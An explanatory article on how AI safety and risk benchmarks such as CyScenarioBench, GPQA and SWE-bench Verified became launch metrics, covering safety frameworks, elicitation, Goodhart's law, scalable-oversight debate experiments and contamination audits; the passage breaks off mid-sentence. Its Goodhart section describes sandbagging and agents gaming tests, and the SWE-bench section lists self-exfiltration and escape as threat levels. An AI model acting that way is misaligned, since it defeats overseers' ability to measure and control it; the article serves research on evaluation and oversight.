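# Risk-Assessment Benchmarks as Headline Metrics in AI Model Launches

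## What risk evaluations and launch benchmarks are each for

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with human experts. Before releasing a large AI model, developers use benchmarks in risk evaluations, which some researchers call dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether the model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. At release, developers publish a launch table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its predecessors and rivals. A score that a developer features there or in other marketing is a headline metric. Since 2023, several tests that researchers built to warn of danger, or to help people supervise and govern AI, have become headline metrics.

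### The tests behind one launch table

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The launch table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the model on fourteen tests with two earlier Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The makers of those tests built them for quite different reasons.

CyScenarioBench is the benchmark that most clearly came out of risk work. Irregular, an AI security company, built it to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack with little human help, or guide an unskilled person through one. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, staff study a real incident, map the attacker's decisions as a tree of possible paths, and then build a new simulated network around that tree, with defensive monitoring and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive.

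Two neighbouring rows also concern skills with harmful uses. CVE Rediscovery deals with software flaws already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and "de novo binder design" is the design of new proteins that attach to a chosen target. In these two rows and in CyScenarioBench, the figure in the Fable 5.2 column is for another product, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

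Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index come from research comparing AI with people. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI made the exam to measure expert academic knowledge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents given real paid freelance projects produce work at least as good as a professional's.

Commercial tests make up much of the rest. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, made AutomationBench to decide which models it should deploy (Clifton, 2026, *Introducing AutomationBench*). Each task puts an agent into a simulated business with customer records, an inbox and a calendar, and a program then checks whether the right records changed and the right messages went out. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made FrontierCode to measure whether the maintainers of a software project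 would accept a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote the original tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes a private test in which agents produce the spreadsheets, presentations and memos for four multi-week office projects. A group named Proximal made FrontierSWE, which sets very long programming problems, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

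Terminal-Bench-Science, by contrast, is meant to steer AI development. Researchers led from Stanford University collect laboratory workflows that scientists want AI to handle. According to Terminal-Bench, scientists contribute the workflows and "frontier labs optimize against them". The four remaining rows cover everyday product abilities: broad web research (*WANDR*), operating a computer (OSWorld), controlling simulated robots (RoboDojo Sim) and reading charts (Chartography).

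### How a risk evaluation leads to a safeguard

A risk evaluation has consequences because of a safety framework, a policy in which a developer ties levels of dangerous ability to the safeguards it must then apply. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer first writes a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and which part of the route they cannot manage today. It then chooses tests that show whether a model could supply the missing part. Next it compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must put the corresponding safeguard in place before going further.

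Anthropic's treatment of chemical and biological weapons illustrates the steps. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes two thresholds, CB-1 for abilities relevant to making known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for abilities relevant to making new ones. The concern behind CB-2 is that a model could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only CB-1, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to the Fable models. On Fable 5.2, safeguards of this type send many biology questions to a less capable model.

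Deciding whether a test result meets such a threshold takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes one of the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, in which teams worked on a problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5's help, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which higher number would have changed the answer. The objection seems fair, because Anthropic defines the threshold by what a person could do with the model, and no score translates into that automatically.

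### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

It is much easier to use a test to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network once under fair conditions, it has the ability, even if it failed a hundred times before. To rule the ability out, an evaluator has to show that the model failed because it lacked the ability, and not because it had too little computing time, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt, or because it refused a task it could have done.

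Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The amount of computing power alone can change the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used per attempt, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau in the range tested. A model that fails on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one that a determined attacker could afford.

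Refusals and safeguards also hide ability. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, an option outsiders rarely have. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of that model ran into this problem in 2026, when they could not readily tell whether it or a weaker substitute had answered their questions. A low score under those conditions is good evidence of how the product performs, but not of what the underlying model can do.

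Even with good access, an evaluator's tasks may be too easy to reveal a model's limits. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find an upper limit to its abilities quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on other evidence, including trends across earlier models. In September METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.2, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. Its verdict, published on the same day as the launch table, was a degree of belief: METR was uncertain but thought full automation of AI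 research unlikely.

A developer that cannot rule out an ability may act as if the model has it. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* notes that OpenAI did this when it placed GPT-5.3-Codex at the "High" level for cybersecurity as a precaution, before it had definitive evidence.

### What a launch benchmark does, and where the two jobs collide

A launch benchmark helps people choose between products. Companies that buy access to a model seldom have time to try every rival on their own work, and a shared test is a quicker substitute. Journalists rely on launch benchmarks too. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, led with record scores and a 20% price cut. Comparison services combine the tests into rankings. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* presents an index of nine tests, and the site's list of evaluations includes AutomationBench, FrontierCode and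 Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic's table includes some version of all three.

Laboratories also use the same numbers as internal goals. A team that wants a better coding model needs a way to measure "better", and a respected public test provides one that colleagues, managers and customers already understand. The Terminal-Bench team says its first benchmark helped drive progress in coding agents by defining what the leading laboratories "measure and optimize for".

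A company that hopes to impress customers has good reason to draw out a model's best performance, which also helps a risk assessor. Anthropic, for example, gives most scores in its table at each model's highest available effort. But buyers look for high scores, so a seller benefits from any increase, whatever its cause. A risk assessor needs the score to match the danger, and is worse off if it rises because the model has practised the test. Near a capability threshold, the developer may even prefer a low score, because a high one brings safeguards that cost money and annoy customers.

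Risk evaluations and launch benchmarks also need to test different systems and different skills. A customer wants to know how the product performs with its safeguards on, and Anthropic scores its own models that way in most rows. In the cyber and protein rows, it instead reports scores for Mythos 5.2 or for models "without safeguards". Those scores are closer to what a risk assessor would ask for, but most readers of the table cannot buy the systems tested. Endor Labs, a security vendor with its own benchmark, pointed out that the cyber tests in the Fable 5 launch mostly measured offence and the reproduction of known flaws, whereas a company defending its software needs to repair them.

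Launch benchmarks and risk evaluations also conflict, less obviously, over difficulty. A test that ranks products has to be hard but not impossible for the best current models, so its makers keep adjusting it to keep the ranking informative. Terminal-Bench-Science calibrated its first 70 tasks against the strongest models at the time and, as Terminal-Bench explains, will retire tasks that agents saturate. A risk test should be set at the point where the danger begins, regardless of what current models can do, and stay there long enough for someone to notice a model crossing it.

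### Terms for reading a score

Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model or its training to raise a particular score. It is ordinary engineering practice, and Anthropic's product page advertises Fable 5.2's skill at hill-climbing machine-learning metrics for users. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the achievable maximum that they no longer distinguish one model from another. That maximum can be below 100% if the answer key has errors. Irregular said it built a new cyber test partly because older ones were saturated.

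Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. One defence is a canary string, a unique marker in the test files that lets developers filter them out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that Terminal-Bench includes one. A stronger defence is a held-out set, tasks that the makers withhold from the public and from developers. Irregular withholds all its scenarios, and Zapier withholds part of AutomationBench.

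A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. A good scaffold can raise a score without any change in the model, so the Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives results for each pairing of model and agent. FrontierSWE's makers instead run every model in the same minimal scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Epoch AI computes it on DeepSWE, another coding test, by running the whole set four times and taking the fraction of attempts that pass. Pass@4 counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The 30% is more relevant to a customer who wants the job done the first time, while an attacker who can easily retry has a success rate closer to 76%.

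### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, and benchmarks provide examples of all four.

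The regressional type comes from noise. Suppose a score is the sum of true ability A and luck e, which are independent and normally distributed. A model that scores d points above average then has an expected ability only d × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(e)) points above average. If the variance of ability is three times that of luck, a model that scores 8 points above average has an expected ability 6 points above average. Picking the best of several results makes this worse, because the best result is more likely to have been lucky. FrontierCode averages five runs at each level of reasoning effort, which reduces the noise, but then reports the best level, which reintroduces a little of it.

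In the extremal type, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extreme. When coding models were weak, passing automatic tests was usually a sign that a model was more useful. That sign is less reliable among high-scoring models. Lu and colleagues cite METR's experiments, in which these models often wrote code that passed the tests but that human maintainers would have rejected.

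Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal it is meant to track. Chemistry students who can answer hard textbook questions tend to be better in the laboratory, because years of study produce both skills. But training a model on thousands of similar questions can raise its exam score without improving its laboratory skill.

In the adversarial type, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure because someone else relies on it. A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Cognition looks for such loopholes in FrontierCode in advance by having each task's writer act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get a passing grade for a deliberately wrong solution. In a risk evaluation, the exploit can also lower the score. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can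 make only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and a model that recognises the test can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

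## How GPQA went from an oversight experiment to a science score, 2023 to 2026

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues from New York University and Anthropic published it in November 2023, intending it for experiments on how people can supervise an AI whose answers they cannot check themselves. According to LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, it became one of the most widely adopted science tests of 2024 and 2025.

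### The supervision problem

Developers train models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they rated highly. How well this works depends on how well the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model is better at chemistry than the person rating it, a wrong answer that sounds right can get a high rating, and training then reinforces the error.

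Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In a simpler method, consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline to compare debate against.

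Testing an oversight method requires a model that knows more than the judge, and experts who know more than the model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) traces this design, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to answer questions correctly with the model's help, and the experimenter checks their answers against the experts'. Experts must be able to answer the questions, or there is no reliable answer key. The questions must also be too hard for a clever non-expert to answer with a search engine, because otherwise the oversight method could get credit for answers the non-expert looked up.

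Earlier debate experiments had mostly created the gap between debaters and judge artificially. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts, and hid the text from the judge, so the debaters' only advantage was having read it. An AI that surpasses its supervisors will more likely do so through knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA offered that kind of gap.

### Writing and checking the questions

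Rein and colleagues hired specialists who held or were pursuing PhDs to write questions in their own fields. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise it after reading their comments. Skilled people from other fields also tried to answer, with unrestricted web access. The writers earned bonuses when the experts got a question right and when the outsiders got it wrong.

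The main set has 448 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA for other purposes, reports the original results. Experts scored 65%, while the outsiders scored 34% despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39%.

An expert score of 65% looks low for a test whose answers experts are supposed to know. Part of the shortfall comes from clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect, and discounting these raises the score to 74%, according to LabIndex. The rest could come from hard questions, or from questions where the answer key is wrong or disputable.

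That doubt is one reason for the Diamond subset, which keeps 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the outsiders did not. Expert accuracy on Diamond would be 100% if the rule had been applied strictly, but LabIndex lists it as 81.3%, presumably because some questions qualified after an expert conceded a mistake. Diamond still has a more trustworthy answer key than the full set, and it is cheaper to run because it has fewer than half the questions. Developers had good reason to prefer it, and once a few had published Diamond scores, their rivals needed to publish theirs for comparison.

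Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD experts reach 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, but those scores come from the 448-question main set. A model that scores 94% on Diamond is 29 points ahead of the 65% figure but only about 13 points ahead of the 81.3% that experts scored on the Diamond questions.

### From "graduate level" to "PhD-level"

Anthropic included GPQA Diamond in the launch table for its Claude 3 models in March 2024, labelled as graduate-level reasoning. The largest model, Opus, scored 50.4%. Anthropic was already using the test differently, to compare Claude 3 with GPT-4 and Google's models without involving a human supervisor.

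In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and said it exceeded human PhD-level accuracy on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI had recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, and o1 scored 77.3% on single attempts. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Describing the model itself as "PhD-level" can obscure that qualification.

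Later scores rose quickly and then stopped rising. Scores from December 2025 to March 2026 are developers' own figures, as collected in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*.

| Date | Model | Developer | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 50.4% |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 77.3% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 93.2% |
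| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 94.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 94.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 94.1% |

Developers do not seem to have inflated these scores much, at least where someone has checked. When Epoch AI ran the test itself, for example, it got 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google had reported 86.4%. The difference is about three questions, which a change in prompt or sampling settings could easily produce.

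The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which placed human groups and models on a common scale of benchmark difficulty, notes that the experts in such comparisons worked under time limits. It takes an expert-level score to mean only that a model matched experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended questions. Rein expressed a similar reservation in September 2025 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He described GPQA as roughly PhD-level and mostly saturated, but said that models that could answer such questions still often failed at everyday jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. By then he was working at METR on a measure based on how long a task takes a person rather than on how few people can do it.

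### Saturation and removal

By 2026 the leading models scored too close together for GPQA to rank them. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70% as of September 1, 2026. One Diamond question is worth about half a percentage point, so a question and a half separates first place from third. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

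The top GPQA scores may have no room left to rise. Epoch AI estimates, according to LabIndex, that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, in which case a model that got only the valid ones right would score near 92%. The best models now exceed that, so either the estimate is somewhat pessimistic or the models have learned to give the expected answer to some faulty questions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found fewer problems: experts who reviewed the Diamond set disagreed with the original writers on seven questions, which were marked as unreliable. A perfect score on the remaining questions would be 96.5% of the full set, and Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

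In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the 94.1% GPQA score, called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it for future models. The card's summary table already left GPQA out. The launch table for the next model, Fable 5.1, opened with Terminal-Bench-Science. According to the software company Vellum, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on that test, more than double Fable 5's 24.7%, a larger gain than was still possible on GPQA. The table for Fable 5.2 also omits GPQA but includes Humanity's Last Exam, a harder academic test from 2025.

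Fable 5's safeguards made the model hard for outsiders to test, and they also sent many GPQA questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to about 55.6% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. More than a third of the questions therefore triggered the safeguards, on an exam that has been public since 2023.

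### What oversight researchers did with GPQA

Google DeepMind ran the fullest test of GPQA's original purpose. Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, two of them made from GPQA, and sampled 128 questions from each set. They cut the answer choices for every GPQA question to the correct one and one wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, which stood in for human supervisors.

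In the ordinary version of GPQA, the judge and the debaters saw the same question. In a second, "extractive" version, the debaters could also read and quote the expert's explanation of the right answer, which the judge could not see. Comparing the two is useful because the questions are the same, but the debaters' advantage is skill in the first and hidden information in the second.

Across the three extractive sets, where some text was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. The benefit mostly disappeared across the five text-only sets without hidden information, including ordinary GPQA. On those, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.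 Some of debate's earlier success on reading tests probably came from passing hidden text to the judge, which is a much easier problem than the one GPQA poses.

Debate did have one advantage that matters for training. When the stronger model chose its own side and chose wrongly, weak judges caught the mistake far more often in a debate than in a consultancy, though debate made them somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly. Kenton and colleagues considered the results weakly promising. They did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, and they used no human judges, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about skilled human non-experts, the people GPQA's questions were designed to be hard for.

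Recchia and colleagues used GPQA to study whether a supervisor can find the error in a bad argument. For each Diamond question, they prepared a correct step-by-step solution and a deceptive one that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote most of them so that a non-expert with web access might still believe them. AI models then had to classify a solution as sound or flawed and, if flawed, identify its first error. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. An experiment that recorded only the verdict would miss cases where a supervisor correctly rejects a solution for the wrong reason. The error labels are debatable, however. Even a model given both solutions, labelled, matched the experts' label for the first error only 74% of the time.

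Saturation has since made GPQA less useful for this work too. In 2023 GPT-4 scored only five points higher than the outsiders, so it had little expertise beyond theirs. By 2026 a person who accepts every answer from a leading model will get about 95% of Diamond right. An oversight method could improve on that for only around ten questions, and the answer key is doubtful for some of them. Researchers can still run oversight experiments by instructing a model to argue for a wrong answer or by using older models, and Recchia and colleagues defend saturated datasets on the grounds that older models can be used. But the period in which the best models were well ahead of the outsiders and still often wrong lasted perhaps two years.

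Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found most available benchmarks either saturated or unreliably labelled, so they used programming problems and abstract puzzles instead. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate significantly improved the accuracy of human judges, while consultancy made them more confident but not more accurate.

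### Whether GPQA counts as a safety test

GPQA's most distinctive feature, that outsiders failed it even with web access, makes sense only because it came out of safety research. Someone who just wanted a hard science exam would not have needed to pay outsiders to attempt it. But GPQA was never a risk evaluation. The questions do not ask for dangerous knowledge, and no score on them marks the point at which a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports GPQA in the chapter on capabilities, next to mathematics and coding, and puts the chemical and biological risk tests in the chapter of evaluations for the Responsible Scaling Policy.

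A high GPQA score carries some safety information. If a model gets 94% on questions that most skilled outsiders get wrong even with a search engine, those outsiders will often be unable to tell when the model is wrong, so the supervision problem already exists in at least one domain. Launch announcements presented this gap between the model and skilled outsiders as a selling point. Still, GPQA is a weaker example of a co-opted safety test than the cyber-offence suites, because developers who advertised it were not advertising a dangerous ability and no safeguard depended on the score.

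## SWE-bench Verified as a risk measure and as the headline coding score, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the academics who created SWE-bench, an earlier test. Unlike GPQA, it was part of a safety framework from the start. OpenAI used it to track how well models could work on their own, one of the four risk areas in its Preparedness Framework. Rival developers soon adopted it as the standard way to advertise a model's coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI advised the industry to stop reporting scores on it.

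### How SWE-bench grades a repair

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python and hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report faults in a project by opening an "issue". A contributor then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with small automatic checks called unit tests. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

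The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the repair. It has to edit the code to fix the issue without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that grading uses two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, so they check the repair. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original repair, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

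This kind of grading is inexpensive and needs no human judge. But the contributors wrote the tests to check their own repairs, so an agent that correctly fixes the fault in a different way can still fail.

### Why OpenAI needed a cleaner set

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI included autonomy because people could use a model that acts alone for large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. A model would also need autonomy to copy itself out of a company's control, improve itself or acquire resources. The framework set four levels of risk.

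| Level of model autonomy | Ability, in brief | What OpenAI could do with a model at this level after mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes single actions when told to | Release it |
| Medium | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small, self-contained code base | Release it |
| High | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production code base | Develop it further, but not release it |
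| Critical | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes current security, or does AI research fully autonomously | Stop developing it |

OpenAI counted software engineering towards the Medium level and tracked it with several evaluations, including SWE-bench. A Medium rating did not delay a release, so the test served only as an early indicator. It also fitted the definitions loosely, because repairing a real project is harder than working on the toy code bases in the Medium definition, but most repairs are far smaller than the open-ended research that defined High.

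In August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench and 43% of an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite. OpenAI suspected that these scores were too low because some tasks were close to impossible. Impossible tasks are a more serious problem in a risk evaluation, where they make a model look less capable than it is, than in a product comparison, where every model fails them and the ranking stays the same.

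For example, in one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The maintainers chose to retire the setting, and their test checked for a warning whose exact wording they had settled on in a later discussion. The user's report did not mention a warning and the agent had no access to the discussion, so an agent that simply made the setting work would have failed the test.

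### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Three developers independently labelled each problem. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and they estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer. OpenAI discarded any problem that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either scale.

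The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems for these or other faults, which left roughly 540. To make a set of 500, it kept as many as possible of the problems that would take more than an hour to solve and chose the rest at random.

Few long tasks were available for SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers expected 196 of its 500 tasks to take less than 15 minutes and only 45 to take more than an hour. A perfect score would therefore mainly show that a model can make short repairs to existing Python projects.

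GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, solved 33.2% of the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which alone could have explained the rise. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty band and found that they had risen there too, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks. This supports OpenAI's view that the original set had understated what agents could do.

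Two of the cautions in OpenAI's announcement proved important later. OpenAI said that risk assessors have to allow for outsiders improving a model after its release, because GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks, which all came from public GitHub projects.

### The standard coding score

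SWE-bench Verified suited launch tables well because anyone could download it, engineers had checked it, and its tasks came from software that people use. Anthropic reported 49.0% when it announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Google reported 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

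*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes companies choosing which coding tools to buy based on the same scores that laboratories use to promote them. As coding agents became a major product, a lead of a few points on this test, each equal to five more tasks solved, could affect sales.

Progress slowed in late 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. About 95 tasks remained unsolved, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

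### What became of the risk category

By then the Medium level no longer existed. In January 2025, OpenAI had rated o3-mini as its first model to reach Medium on autonomy, citing better coding and research engineering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, dropped the terms "low" and "medium" on the grounds that they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. By OpenAI's account, then, no safeguard had depended on the level that SWE-bench Verified was used to track.

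The 2025 framework also split up the autonomy category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, which means OpenAI must measure new models for it and prepare safeguards. OpenAI moved two other parts, a model's ability to carry out long plans without direction and its ability to survive and replicate, to research categories because it thought their threat models were not yet mature enough.

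A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model. The ability to make short bug fixes is weak evidence of such an effect, but OpenAI moved SWE-bench Verified into the new category and reported it among the self-improvement tests in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. OpenAI also featured the score in that month's launch announcement, using it as both risk evidence and advertising.

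OpenAI has since found that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally at the High threshold, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section for the evaluations behind the rating. The framework may soon change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

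OpenAI's preparedness researchers built three more suites for the same kind of ability, but none became a standard headline metric across the industry. MLE-bench (2024) enters agents in 75 past machine-learning competitions. SWE-Lancer (2025) gives them freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, and PaperBench (2025) asks them to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. SWE-Lancer came closest, as OpenAI included models' notional earnings on it when it launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. MLE-bench and PaperBench appeared mostly in the risk sections of OpenAI's system cards. None of the three is in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2. One reason may be that reproducing a research paper takes an agent many hours and is hard to grade, while a SWE-bench task needs only a short run and a set of unit tests. SWE-bench also had an academic leaderboard and a following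 before OpenAI adapted it.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that o3, a model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem that one of them flagged.

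The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI describes such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had "narrow" tests, which require implementation details that the issue never mentions. Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check for functionality that the issue did not ask for, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

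A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, has a narrow test. To resolve the issue, an agent must make pylint's diagram generator use type hints, which are notes in the code that say what kind of value a variable should hold. The original fix added a helper function named "get_annotation", a name that nothing in the issue suggests. The test file starts by importing a function with that name, so if an agent writes equally good code under another name, or without a separate function, the import fails and the tests never run.

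Wide tests usually come from a pull request that addressed several issues. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request addressed three issues, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the point where progress had slowed. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those could have tests lenient enough to pass faulty repairs, an error that a review of failures is unlikely to find.

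### How OpenAI looked for memorised fixes

Unlike flawed tests, which lower a score, contamination can raise it. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, a detail from the project's published release notes.

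OpenAI then built an automated test for memorised solutions. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the tests and the original human fix (the "gold patch"). It had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the other model, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained.

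GPT-5 had the answer when it asked questions, so it might have given the answer away. For each apparent case of strong contamination, OpenAI used another judge to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Staff also reviewed the examples of strong contamination that the company published.

All three models had memorised at least some of the material:

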